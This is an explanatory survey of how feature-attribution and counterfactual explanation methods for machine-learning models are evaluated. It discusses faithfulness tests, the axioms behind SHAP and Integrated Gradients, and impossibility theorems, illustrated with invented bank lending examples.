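- Scrambling the later layers leaves the earlier ones intact. If the earlier layers ignore a patch of grass, the scrambled network will ignore it too, so a faithful explanation should stay partly the same.
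- The check rewards maps for changing, and random noise changes more than almost anything else. A map made of noise can therefore get an excellent result.

Noise can do well on tests that scramble the network, and an edge detector can do well on tests that remove the least important pixels, although neither explains anything. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) gives another example, Fake-CAM, a deliberately wrong attribution that can outperform leading methods on existing tests. Tests of other properties can't replace tests of faithfulness. In *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) propose an index of how little explanations change after small changes to the input or the model, and present it as a complement to tests of faithfulness. An explanation that attributed every decision to debt would get a perfect score on this index.

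### Planting a known answer

The most direct way to check a test is to use it where we already know which explanation is right. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) does this for explanations that language models write in words. It builds on an earlier measure called diagnosticity, which is the share of cases where a test gives a faithful explanation a better score than an unfaithful one:

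$$D(F) = \frac{1}{|Z|}\sum_{(u,v) \in Z} \mathbf{1}\left[u \succ_F v\right]$$

Each pair in $Z$ contains a faithful explanation $u$ and an unfaithful one $v$, and the bracket counts as 1 if test $F$ ranks $u$ higher. If the two explanations never tie, a test that guesses at random will average 0.5. The researchers create the pairs by editing the model, so they know which explanation is faithful. For example, if they change a fact that the model uses to answer a question, the test should rank an explanation that cites the new fact above one that cites the old fact.

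Planted answers are good at exposing bad tests. If a test rates an explanation we know to be false above the true one, we have reason to distrust it, as Hooker and colleagues' artificial data showed for removal without retraining. But a test that passes with planted answers may still fail on an ordinary model. Tomsett and colleagues tried planting answers in an early experiment with pictures generated by simple rules. This restricted them to very simple models, and the results were of limited use because they didn't match what happened with more complex models and data.

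It can also be hard to know what we have planted. Yona and Greenfeld designed the espresso task so that a network could be accurate only by using the right object, but their network was right only about 77% of the time. It might have relied on something else in some pictures, in which case a faithful map would have looked wrong. Editing a model brings us closer to knowing what it does, but the edited model might still partly rely on the old fact.

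Planted answers are most useful when every reasonable reading of an explanation leads to the same verdict. If one object determines the label and the other is irrelevant, the first is both sufficient and necessary for the prediction. But real data often contain overlapping information, like the records at the two bureaus. Even with the bank's whole formula as the planted answer, we can't say whether "bureau 1" or "debt" is the better one-word explanation until someone specifies what the explanation is supposed to claim.

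## Can a set of axioms single out one correct method?

Because tests of faithfulness conflict, some researchers have tried to choose an explanation method by mathematical proof instead. They state properties, called axioms, that every good method should have, and try to prove that only one method has them all. Sundararajan and colleagues took this approach to design Integrated Gradients because they could not think of an experiment that would distinguish a faulty explanation method from a badly behaved model or from side effects of altering the input.

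The best-known proofs concern feature attribution, so even a perfect proof wouldn't show that attributions are better than rationales or counterfactuals. But with such a proof, we would know which attributions to believe when two methods disagree.

### The axioms behind SHAP

SHAP treats the features as players in a game, where $v(S)$ is the payoff that a group of players $S$ could get on its own. For a model, $v(S)$ is the output when only the features in $S$ are present. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is then

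$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\left[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\right]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ features, and the fraction is the share of feature orderings in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. For the second bank's risk score, the formula gives each of the three features 0.3, as before.

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, give the four axioms that people usually cite in support of this formula. One is completeness, and the others are:

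- Symmetry: two features that always make the same difference get the same attribution.
- Dummy: a feature that never makes a difference gets 0.
- Linearity: if we add two games together, each feature's attributions add up too.

Sharing out the risk score, $0.6 \times \max(x_1, x_2) + 0.3x_3$, shows why only one method satisfies all four axioms. Since every feature is 0 or 1, the score equals $0.6x_1 + 0.6x_2 - 0.6x_1x_2 + 0.3x_3$. Linearity means we can share out each term separately. Only bureau 1 matters in the first term, so the dummy axiom gives the other features 0 and completeness gives bureau 1 the 0.6. The bureaus play the same role in the third term, so symmetry and completeness give them −0.3 each. Each bureau therefore gets 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3, and debt gets 0.3. The same argument works for any game, because we can always break $v$ into terms like these.

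Lundberg and Lee used a shorter list, adapted from a 1985 theorem by the economist H. P. Young. Their "local accuracy" is the same as completeness. "Missingness" requires an attribution of 0 for any feature absent from the original input. "Consistency" means that if we change a model so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present, its attribution mustn't fall. They claimed that only Shapley values have all three properties. *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* (2017) includes the heading "SHAP values are the only consistent feature attributions".

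This claim was wrong, because Young's theorem also requires symmetry, which Lundberg and Lee thought they could leave out. Suppose we always reveal the risk score's features in the same order: bureau 1, bureau 2, debt. The attributions are 0.6, 0 and 0.3. They add up as required, and each is one of its feature's possible contributions, so it can't fall when those contributions rise. This method has all three properties but gives identical bureaus different attributions. Sundararajan and Najmi published a counterexample of this kind, and van Batenburg (2025), in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, proved a corrected theorem that includes symmetry. The correction only slightly weakens the case for SHAP, since few people would want a method that favours a feature because it is revealed first.

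### The axioms behind Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients is one of a class of path methods. A path method moves from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$ along some path $\gamma(t)$ and credits each feature with the changes in output that its own movement causes:

$$A_i(x) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\gamma(t))}{\partial x_i}\,\gamma_i'(t)\,dt$$

Integrated Gradients uses the straight line $\gamma(t) = x' + t(x - x')$. Each feature then moves at a constant rate of $x_i - x'_i$, so the integral reduces to the formula given earlier, the average slope times the distance travelled.

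Sundararajan and colleagues first claimed that only path methods satisfy completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance, which means that two networks with the same output for every input must get the same attributions. They then claimed that Integrated Gradients is the only path method that also satisfies symmetry. Anyone who wants an explanation to describe the steps inside a network would reject implementation invariance.

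Both claims needed repair. The first relied on a theorem about sharing the cost of a project, where extra demand never lowers the cost and nobody pays a negative share. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) point out in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* that neither condition holds for neural networks. Without these conditions, the axioms allow paths that double back. For example, suppose a model multiplies two features, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 1). A path could go from (0, 0) to (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1), return to (0, 0), and then go through (1, 0) to (1, 1). This path gives −1 to the first feature and +2 to the second. These add up to the correct total of 1, but the first feature gets a negative attribution even though raising it never lowers the output.

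Lundstrom and colleagues rule this out with another axiom, non-decreasing positivity. It requires that no attribution be negative if the output never falls as the features move from the baseline towards their actual values. The remaining methods average over paths on which no feature reverses direction. They include Integrated Gradients, which uses a single straight path, and Shapley values with a fixed baseline, which average over every path that changes one feature at a time.

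The second claim failed because the symmetry axiom applies only when two interchangeable features have equal values and equal baselines. A path that is straight in those cases and curved in all others still satisfies the axiom. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) closes this gap by requiring that attributions stay the same when we change a feature's units, for example from Fahrenheit to Celsius. The paper also proves that several other lists of axioms single out Integrated Gradients.

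Integrated Gradients and Shapley values now both have sound uniqueness theorems, but the two methods still disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues compare them on a function that returns the smaller of two inputs. A lender might use such a function to score couples by the lower of their two incomes, in thousands of pounds. If one partner earns £10,000 and the other £30,000, the couple scores 10. With a baseline of zero for both incomes, Integrated Gradients gives all 10 points to the lower earner, whose income limits the score all the way from the baseline to the actual incomes. Shapley values give each partner 5 points, because the couple would score 0 without either income. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one of these answers is "somewhat subjective".

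The theorems show that the methods disagree because of the axioms they don't share. One list of axioms for Integrated Gradients includes proportionality, which requires each feature to get credit in proportion to its size when the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero. This makes sense for partners who put money into the same investment, but less sense for a model that combines age with blood pressure. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn suggest choosing the method whose more specific axioms suit the situation, and consider it "unlikely that there is a single best attribution method".

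### Choosing how to remove a feature

A larger problem is that the Shapley axioms apply to the game $v$, and someone has to decide how to turn the model into that game. Lundberg and Lee acknowledge that their theorem holds only once we define what it means for a feature to be missing.

Suppose two credit bureaus always hold identical records. Half of all applicants have missed payments, recorded as 1, and the rest have a 0. The model outputs $x_1$, the first bureau's record, and ignores $x_2$, the second bureau's. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) use this model in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. For an applicant with missed payments, both features are 1 and so is the output. The table gives $v$ for each set of known features under three ways of filling in the unknown ones.

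| How we fill in an unknown feature | Neither known | Only $x_1$ known | Only $x_2$ known | Both known | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set it to a baseline of 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 and 0 |
| Average over all applicants, ignoring the known feature | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 and 0 |
| Average over applicants who match the known feature | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 and 0.25 |

In the second row, we remove features independently, so learning $x_2$ doesn't change the expected output. In the third row, we account for the correlation, so once we learn that $x_2$ is 1, we know that $x_1$ is 1 too, and the expected output rises from 0.5 to 1. Whichever feature we reveal first gets 0.5 and the other gets nothing, so each averages 0.25.

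All three rows satisfy the Shapley axioms. The third row satisfies the dummy axiom even though the model never uses $x_2$, because the axiom applies to $v$, and $x_2$ makes a difference in that row's game.

Sundararajan and Najmi call such variants the "many Shapley values" and argue that they make the uniqueness result meaningless. In their example, a simple model of diabetes progression used only three of the ten features in the data, but the method that respects correlations also gave weight to the other seven. The method has another problem with real data. If an applicant's exact income, debts and job history each occur only once in the training data, any one of them identifies her. Whichever we reveal first then gets all the credit, so they all end up with equal attributions, however the model uses them.

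### The arguments for each choice

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP by the third row but approximated it by the second, which is easier to calculate. Janzing and colleagues argue that the approximation is the right definition. To explain a model, we want to know what happens when we set one of its inputs, and setting $x_2$ changes nothing, whereas observing $x_2$ also gives us information about $x_1$. They add that this argument requires no knowledge of causes in the outside world, since we already know that a program's inputs cause its output. Attributions to unused features could also lead someone checking a bank's model for discrimination to conclude that it uses a feature the bank deliberately left out.

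The main argument for respecting correlations is that independent removal creates impossible inputs. In our example, it runs the model on applicants with missed payments at only one bureau, who do not exist. This is harmless for a model as simple as $x_1$, but for a neural network it raises the same problem of unnatural inputs as the tests of faithfulness. *shapr* (2025), which describes software for the correlated version, warns that outputs for such inputs have little practical relevance. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) also cites an argument that only the correlated version is consistent with the standard axioms of probability. Supporters of independent removal can therefore appeal to the dummy axiom for the model, while supporters of the correlated version can appeal to the axioms of probability.

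Giving weight to an unused feature can even be useful. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues trained a model to predict death within five years without using body mass index. Because body mass index is related to features the model did use, the correlated version still gave it weight. If the unused feature were ethnicity, its weight could alert an auditor that other features were standing in for it.

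Chen and colleagues therefore say the choice depends on the purpose. In one experiment, they ranked the features of loan applicants by their Shapley values and set them to their average values one at a time, starting with the top-ranked. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when they used the independent version's rankings. In another experiment, they used real gene measurements from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The correlated version found more of the 40.

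The loan result is weaker evidence than it looks because the test repeated the method's own calculation. The model was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features to get the log odds of default. For such a model, a feature's independent Shapley value is exactly the change in the log odds when we set that feature to its average. The gene result also depended partly on the model. When Chen and colleagues trained a model that spread its weights over related genes, the independent version credited those genes too.

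*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a third position, which uses knowledge of how the features affect one another. If the first bureau copied its records from the second, changing $x_2$ would change $x_1$, and both features would get 0.25. If the second copied from the first, changing $x_2$ would have no effect on the output, and $x_2$ would get 0. The attributions then depend on which bureau copied from the other, and we can't discover that from the model or from the data, where the two records always match.

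Each of these choices has difficulties. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) notes that respecting correlations requires a further model of how the features are related, while removing features independently relies on the original model's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. Researchers haven't settled on one version since. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the correlated version as standard, but *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) lists both as the most natural and common choices.

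### Features that didn't matter to the decision

Huang and Marques-Silva object that Shapley values can give weight to features that are irrelevant to a decision, even when the model does use them elsewhere. They call a feature irrelevant to a decision if it belongs to no set of features that guarantees the decision without including anything unnecessary.

For example, suppose a bank lends to anyone who has a guarantor or owns a home. Half of all applicants have a guarantor and half own a home, independently of each other. One applicant has a guarantor but no home, and gets the loan. Her guarantor is enough to qualify her, so her lack of a home doesn't affect the decision. But the probability of a loan is 0.75 if we know nothing about an applicant and 0.5 if we know only that she has no home. Her lack of a home contributes −0.25 if we reveal it first and 0 if we reveal it second, so its Shapley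 value is the average, −0.125. The Shapley value of her having a guarantor is 0.375.

One reply is to keep the Shapley formula but change the game, setting $v(S)$ to 1 if the features in $S$ guarantee the decision and to 0 if they don't. The guarantor then gets 1 and the lack of a home gets 0. But this changes what the values explain. They now show only what secured this applicant's loan, while the old values also reflected that people without homes are less likely to get a loan.

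### Axioms for counterfactual explanations

In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper (2026) apply the same approach to explanations of what would have changed a decision. They consider classifiers with a finite number of possible inputs, treat an explanation as a set of feature values, and propose nine axioms.

| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Success | Every decision gets at least one explanation |
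| Non-triviality | No explanation is empty |
| Equivalence | Inputs with the same decision get the same explanations |
| Feasibility | The explanation contains only values that the input already has |
| Coreness | It contains only values shared by every input with that decision |
| Sceptical validity | Replacing all of its values with any others, and leaving the rest of the input alone, always changes the decision |
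| Novelty | It contains only values that the input doesn't have |
| Strong validity | Every input with these values gets a different decision |
| Weak validity | Putting these values into the input changes the decision |

Amgoud and Cooper prove that seven combinations of these axioms are impossible. One combination is success, feasibility and weak validity. Feasibility restricts the explanation to values the input already has, so putting them back into the input leaves it unchanged. Another is success, non-triviality and coreness. In their example, a classifier recommends the beach whenever the weather is hot, so "hot" is common to every beach recommendation. It recommends the mountains to climbers on mild days and to skiers on freezing ones. These two cases have no value in common, so coreness leaves nothing to put in an explanation of a mountain recommendation.

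They also prove that every remaining combination is possible, except those that accept one axiom while rejecting another that follows from it. Particular sets of axioms lead to five types of counterfactual explanation. Some identify which of the input's current values the decision depends on, and others offer new values that would change the decision. Some explain a single decision, and others explain everything the classifier puts in the same class.

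Nearly all existing methods produce only one of these types, which gives new values that would change a particular decision. An example is "An income of £45,000 would have been enough." For the applicant the first bank refused, this satisfies novelty and weak validity. It fails strong validity, because the bank would still refuse someone who earned £45,000 but had much larger debts. That may not matter to her, but it should matter to a newspaper advising its readers on how to get a loan.

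### What the axioms settle

According to Sarpong and Commey, when we ask which of two conflicting attributions is correct, we are usually asking which axioms we prefer. Stating the axioms makes that choice explicit but doesn't settle it. A refused applicant learns very little from "We used SHAP because it is the only consistent method." If she is told "We compared you with the average applicant and removed each feature independently, so any feature our model doesn't use gets 0", she learns what the numbers mean and has something to dispute. She may still not learn what she wanted to know, since Bilodeau and colleagues have proved that SHAP and Integrated Gradients can satisfy their axioms and fail to reveal how a model behaves.

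## What do the impossibility theorems rule out?

An impossibility theorem proves that no explanation, or no method, can have every property on some list. Amgoud and Cooper proved results of this kind about counterfactual explanations, and other researchers have proved them about feature attribution and about explanations in general. We can often avoid a theorem's conclusion by giving up one of its premises, so we have to look at the premises to see whether the theorem rules out an ideal explanation, a universal method or something much narrower.

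### No approximation is best everywhere

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) shows that eight popular methods, including LIME, KernelSHAP, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, all approximate the model near an input with a weighted sum and report the weights. The methods differ in their neighbourhood, meaning the altered inputs on which the sum should match the model, and in their loss, which measures how badly it fails to match. For example, SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input and tries to match the model's slopes, while LIME switches features on and off and tries to match the model's outputs.

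These choices can change the explanation completely. Suppose the model is $f(x) = x^3$ and we want to explain it at $x = 0$ with a straight line. The gradient there is 0, which suggests that $x$ doesn't matter. If we instead fit the line to all the inputs between $-a$ and $a$, minimising the squared error, its slope is

$$w = \frac{\int_{-a}^{a} x \cdot x^3\,dx}{\int_{-a}^{a} x^2\,dx} = \frac{2a^5/5}{2a^3/3} = 0.6a^2$$

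This gives 0.6 for $a = 1$ and 2.4 for $a = 2$. The result also depends on the loss. If we match slopes instead of outputs over the same inputs, we get $a^2$, which is 1 for $a = 1$ and 4 for $a = 2$.

Han and colleagues' "no free lunch" theorem generalises this. Its premises are a model $f$, a class $\mathcal{G}$ of simple stand-ins, and a loss that is zero only when the stand-in matches the model throughout the neighbourhood. The distance between the model and the class is the worst error of the best stand-in:

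$$d(f, \mathcal{G}) = \min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \max_{x} \ell(f, g, x)$$

The theorem is that however well a stand-in fits its own neighbourhood, its worst error in some other neighbourhood is at least $d$. To prove this, we draw a neighbourhood that stretches from the original input to the input where the stand-in's error is largest. That error is at least $d$, because even the best stand-in has an error of $d$ somewhere.

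For $x^3$ between −2 and 2, the line with the smallest maximum error is $3x$, which is off by at most 2. The gradient at $x = 0$ gives a flat line, which is off by 8 at $x = 2$. But the flat line is better close to zero. At $x = 0.5$, it is off by 0.125, while $3x$ is off by 1.375.

The theorem rules out nothing when the model is a weighted sum, since $d$ is then zero and one explanation can be right everywhere. If the model is nearly a weighted sum, $d$ is small and so is the error that the theorem guarantees. The theorem also doesn't exclude a procedure that fits a new stand-in to each neighbourhood the user specifies. Han and colleagues say that once the neighbourhood is specified, the best explanation is the one that fits best there.

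They also propose choosing a method that returns the model itself whenever the model is simple enough to belong to $\mathcal{G}$. The first bank's formula had slopes of +1 for income, −1 for debts and +1 for years in the job. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad return these slopes, as does C-LIME, a variant of LIME that adds continuous noise. Integrated Gradients, gradient × input, LIME, KernelSHAP and leaving one feature out return each slope multiplied by the feature's value, which for the refused applicant gives +30, −12 and +5.

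For continuous features, Han and colleagues therefore recommend the methods that return the slopes, or a version of Integrated Gradients without the multiplication. For features that are either present or absent, they recommend LIME, KernelSHAP or leaving one feature out, since slopes have no meaning there. None of the eight methods passes for features with more than two separate values, so users would have to design a new one.

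Switching a continuous feature on and off can miss its effect entirely. If a model outputs $\sin(wx)$ and $wx = \pi$, the output is zero whether we keep the feature or set it to zero, so LIME would attribute no effect to the feature.

This rule is useful if people want to know the model's slopes. But the applicant may want to know how many points her income contributed, and then +30 is a better answer than +1. The rule also allows several methods, both for continuous features and for those that are either present or absent, so the user still has to choose a neighbourhood.

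Han and colleagues tested the theorem on a neural network that predicted countries' life expectancy from 20 features. They altered the features that each method ranked lowest and measured how much the output changed, with a smaller change counting as better. When they set those features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients were among the best methods. When they added noise instead, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient were best. Picard and colleagues later found the same division when they varied the baseline in the deletion test.

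### Attributions that do no better than guessing

The no free lunch theorem doesn't settle whether a particular method is good at a particular job. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) ask whether someone who sees only an attribution can tell how the model behaves near the input. For example, could they tell whether the applicant's score would rise if she earned a little more, or whether a medical model responds to a watermark on an X-ray?

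Their theorem covers any feature attribution method that is complete and linear. "Linear" here means that if the model adds up a separate function of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. There are two further premises:

- The feature can vary continuously around the input, and the baseline includes values outside the range we are asking about.
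- The class of possible models is flexible enough to behave in any given way near the input and to follow different straight lines elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

Three more invented banks show how the proof works. Each scores applicants only on income, and its score follows a straight line between each pair of neighbouring incomes in the table. Below £30,000, each score continues along the same line as just above it. The baseline is an income of £45,000, and the applicant earns £30,000.

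| Bank | Score at £30,000 | Score at £35,000 | Score at £45,000 | Attribution for income | Effect of earning £5,000 more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | 50 | 60 | −15 | +5 |
| B | 45 | 40 | 60 | −15 | −5 |
| C | 45 | 50 | 30 | +15 | +5 |

With one feature, completeness requires the attribution to equal the applicant's score minus the baseline's. Banks A and B therefore have the same attribution, although a small raise would help her at A and hurt her at B. Banks A and C treat her identically for any income up to £35,000, but their attributions have opposite signs. Adding debts and job history to the scores wouldn't solve this, because linearity keeps the attributions for income the same as long as each bank adds up separate functions of the features.

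Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any behaviour near the input and any attribution, there is a model that has both, because we can change the function between the input and the baseline until it gives the attribution we chose.

To see what this means for someone using the attributions, suppose she reads −15 and concludes with probability $p$ that a raise would help. She is right about bank A with probability $p$ and right about bank B with probability $1 - p$. These add up to 1, just as they would if she tossed a coin. In general, any rule for drawing conclusions from the attributions satisfies

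$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Specificity is the lowest probability of a correct verdict among models that behave one way, such as those whose scores rise with income, and sensitivity is the lowest probability among models that behave the other way.

The theorem shows that complete and linear methods, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients, aren't guaranteed to do better than chance on these questions when the model could be anything in a flexible class. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) wrongly describes it as a proof that completeness and linearity can't coexist, but SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. The theorem is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that SHAP is wrong half the time about the networks people train.

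Bilodeau and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence about more typical cases. They prove that for a family of very simple models, $ax^n - x$ with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution, the sign of a complete and linear attribution can disagree with the model's actual slope at least a quarter of the time. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets. For a sample of inputs, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range, recorded how the network's output changed, and checked whether the attributions would have predicted the change.

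SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data. None of the methods did well on images, where each feature was a single pixel. The theorem's assumptions are therefore closer to practice than the invented banks might suggest, though the tests only covered small changes to the input.

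The theorem undermines the common inference that a feature has no effect if its Shapley value is near zero. A zero can also arise when positive and negative effects cancel out between the input and the baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues cite an analysis of cancer trials in which the analysts used Shapley values to study eligibility rules, and took a value near zero to mean that a rule had no effect on the measure of patients' survival.

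The theorem still leaves several ways to find out how a model responds to a change in its input. If the model is known to be linear, all the usual methods work. For a sufficiently small change, the gradient always gives the right answer. For larger changes, we can run the model on nearby inputs instead of inferring what it would do. To learn how a £5,000 raise would affect her application, the applicant only needs the bank to rerun the model with her income set to £35,000.

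Checking many features together takes more runs of the model. If we know how fast the output can change, any effect large enough to matter must cover a range of inputs, and random trials will eventually hit it. Under one set of assumptions about how fast the output changes, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to detect over 90% of the cases where ten pixels matter, with no false alarms. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features, so this wouldn't work for a whole photograph.

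### Slopes, contributions and advice

An earlier theorem helps explain why we can learn so little about local behaviour from attributions. In *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) consider models made up of linear pieces, as many neural networks are. Their first requirement, weak dependence, is that an attribution depends only on the linear formula that applies to the input, not on where the input lies within its linear piece. Their second, a broad form of completeness, is that we can calculate the output from the attributions and the input.

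The impossibility theorems prove that no method can satisfy both in general. A linear formula with three features has four parameters: three slopes and a constant. If the first bank started applicants with 30 points instead of 22, every score would rise by 8 but the slopes would stay the same. An explanation that consists only of the slopes would therefore be the same for both versions.

Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness but not weak dependence. In Srinivas and Fleuret's example, a model outputs $x_1 + 3x_2$ when both features are at most 1, and $3x_1 + x_2$ when both are above 1. With a baseline of zero, the input (4, 4) gets attributions of 10 and 6, while (1.5, 1.5) gets 2.5 and 3.5. The ranking reverses even though the same formula, $3x_1 + x_2$, applies to both inputs. This happens because Integrated Gradients also includes the gradients from the part of the path below 1, which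 is a larger share of the path to (1.5, 1.5).

An explanation can satisfy both properties if it covers more than the features. Srinivas and Fleuret's "full-gradients" do this by also assigning a number to each constant inside the network. A large network has too many constants for the full set of numbers to be readable, so they combine everything into a single heat map. The heat map is only an approximation, and the theorem applies to it again.

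Another conflict, between recourse and robustness, arises when people want advice. In *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) require an explanation to point in a direction that would improve a person's outcome enough, whenever she can reach such an improvement. They also require the explanation to be robust, meaning that it changes continuously with the input.

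Suppose a lender scores each request by its distance from £15,000 and accepts any that is at least £5,000 away. Applicants can change their request by at most £6,000. Someone who asks for £12,000 should ask for less, and someone who asks for £18,000 should ask for more. If we write the advice as a number, negative for asking for less and positive for asking for more, and it changes continuously with the request, then it must be zero for some request between £14,000 and £16,000. That applicant would be advised to change nothing, which is wrong because everyone in that range could get a loan by moving in either direction.

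Fokkema and colleagues prove that for any reasonable measure of what the person wants, there is a continuous model that creates this problem. The result also covers counterfactual explanations, whose advice would jump from "ask for £10,000" to "ask for £20,000". In one of the paper's examples, based on van Erven's failed attempts to upload a photograph for a Dutch rail card, an imaginary checker rejects pictures with too little contrast between the person and the background. When the person and background are equally bright, several attribution methods return a blank map, even though darkening the background would get the picture accepted.

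Fokkema and colleagues prefer useful advice that changes abruptly to continuous advice that sometimes fails. They also suggest listing all the options, which removes most of the conflict. For example, applicants who asked for £14,900 and £15,100 could receive the same two suggestions. For some simple models the conflict never arises, because there is always a single nearest input that would be accepted, and this input changes smoothly with the applicant's details.

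### Ranking correlated features

The theorems so far concern one model at a time. Caraker and colleagues instead consider the Rashomon set, all the different models that fit the same data about equally well. Retraining a network from a new random starting point usually gives another member of this set.

Suppose two credit bureaus always hold identical records, and a bank trains two networks to predict risk from them. Network A calculates $0.5x_1 + 0.1x_2$ and network B calculates $0.1x_1 + 0.5x_2$, where $x_i$ is 1 if bureau $i$ reports missed payments and 0 otherwise. Both networks give 0.6 to anyone with missed payments and 0 to everyone else, so the data can't show which is better. But A gives more weight to bureau 1, and B to bureau 2.

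The theorem's only premise is that the Rashomon set contains two models like these, which rank some pair of features in opposite orders. It then says that no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable when the bank retrains, and total, meaning that it puts every pair of features in order. (The paper calls this last property "complete".) The proof takes a few lines:

1. A total ranking must put one bureau first. Suppose it is bureau 1.
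2. A stable ranking must be the same for both networks, so it puts bureau 1 first for B as well.
3. A ranking that is faithful to B must put bureau 2 first, which is a contradiction.

We reach the same contradiction with network A if we start with bureau 2. Caraker and colleagues also checked the proof in Lean, a language for verifying mathematics by computer.

#### How often rankings change

To find out how often this happens, Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets. For each dataset, they trained 20 models with different random seeds, using a popular method that combines many decision trees, and ranked the features by their average absolute SHAP values. They called a dataset unstable if at least one pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 changed order in more than 10% of the models. They found that 52 datasets (68%) were unstable, including 35% of those with fewer than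 20 features and 93% of those with 20 or more.

A single unstable pair is enough to make a dataset count as unstable, so datasets with hundreds of pairs are much more likely to count. The 93% figure therefore doesn't show that most rankings in those datasets are unreliable. The survey also used benchmark datasets, and practitioners who remove redundant features may see fewer changes.

Correlation between features makes their ranking unstable only when the features are also about equally important. In data on 32,581 real loans, applicants' age and length of credit history were closely correlated, but age was about three times as important and the order never changed.

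In a simulation with five related kinds of income, such as salary and bonuses, the main reason given for refusal would have changed for 43% of refused applicants depending on which of 25 retrained models the lender used.

Caraker and colleagues also tested neural networks, for which they had to estimate SHAP values from random samples. To check how much the sampling itself changed the rankings, they repeated the estimate 20 times for a single network, and 11% of feature pairs changed order in more than 10% of the runs. Across 20 retrained networks, 87% of pairs changed order that often, so most of the instability came from differences between the networks.

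#### Averaging over retrained models

The proposed remedy is to train many models, average each feature's attributions across them, and report a tie when the difference is too small to be reliable. This gives up the requirement that the ranking order every pair of features. Averaging over networks A and B gives each bureau 0.3, so they tie. Each average estimates how important the feature is across all the networks the bank might have trained.

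The number of models needed depends on how different the features are. To put two features in the right order at least 95% of the time, we need roughly

$$M \ge 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the true difference between the features' average attributions, and $\sigma$ is how much that difference varies from one model to the next. As $\Delta$ shrinks to zero, the number of models grows without limit, which is why equally important features must be tied.

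On artificial data, averaging over 25 models cut how often pairs changed order from 16–19% to 3–4%. The paper's summary gives a rate of less than 1% with 25 models, but its results don't support this. Two measurements in a breast cancer dataset still changed order 30% of the time with 25 models, and the formula suggests that this pair needs about 120.

#### Which model are we explaining?

The main objection is that stability concerns models other than the one we want to explain. If the bank uses network A, a ranking that puts bureau 1 first is faithful and total, and the bank will get the same ranking every time it explains that network. The theorem doesn't make this ranking wrong. Caraker and colleagues accept that their result describes the Rashomon set rather than a single deployed model, but they point out that regulated companies routinely retrain, audit and compare their models.

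The average can even mislead the person affected. Suppose the applicant proves that bureau 1's record is wrong, but bureau 2 doesn't correct its own. Her risk score falls by 0.5 if the bank uses network A and by 0.1 if it uses network B, so the averaged attribution of 0.3 is wrong in both cases. The average would be more useful to a researcher who wants to learn about missed payments from the data, or to an applicant who expects the bank to retrain its network before she applies again.

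Because of the theorem, we should say whether we are explaining one model or the whole Rashomon set. The theorem doesn't justify the bank using an average to hide what its current model does.

### Short explanations of complicated models

Two other results apply to explanations of any form, including text and diagrams. Both use Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given output.

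Shrisha Rao proved the Complexity Gap Theorem in *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025). According to the article *The Explainability Trilemma*, the theorem shows that an explanation simpler than the model must disagree with it on some input. If a short explanation gave the model's output for every input, we could run it as a program in place of the model, so the model itself would have a description that short.

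The comparison must therefore be with the model's shortest possible description, not the size of its parameter file. If a billion-parameter network had learned exactly the first bank's formula, that one line would be a short and fully faithful explanation of its outputs. The theorem applies to networks whose behaviour we can't compress in this way, but it doesn't establish whether a particular network is one of them.

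According to the same article, Rao concludes that no set of regulations can let companies use models of any power and also guarantee that the explanations will be simple and have little error. A regulator can achieve any two of these three goals.

The disagreement may not matter in practice, because it could occur only on inputs that never arise. In the article's example, a model classifies scans of the retina. A simple explanation could match the model on every scan a doctor will ever see and fail only on physically impossible combinations of measurements. This defence depends on the inputs staying the same, so it could fail if the hospital buys a new scanner or starts treating a different group of patients, or if someone deliberately looks for inputs where the explanation is wrong.

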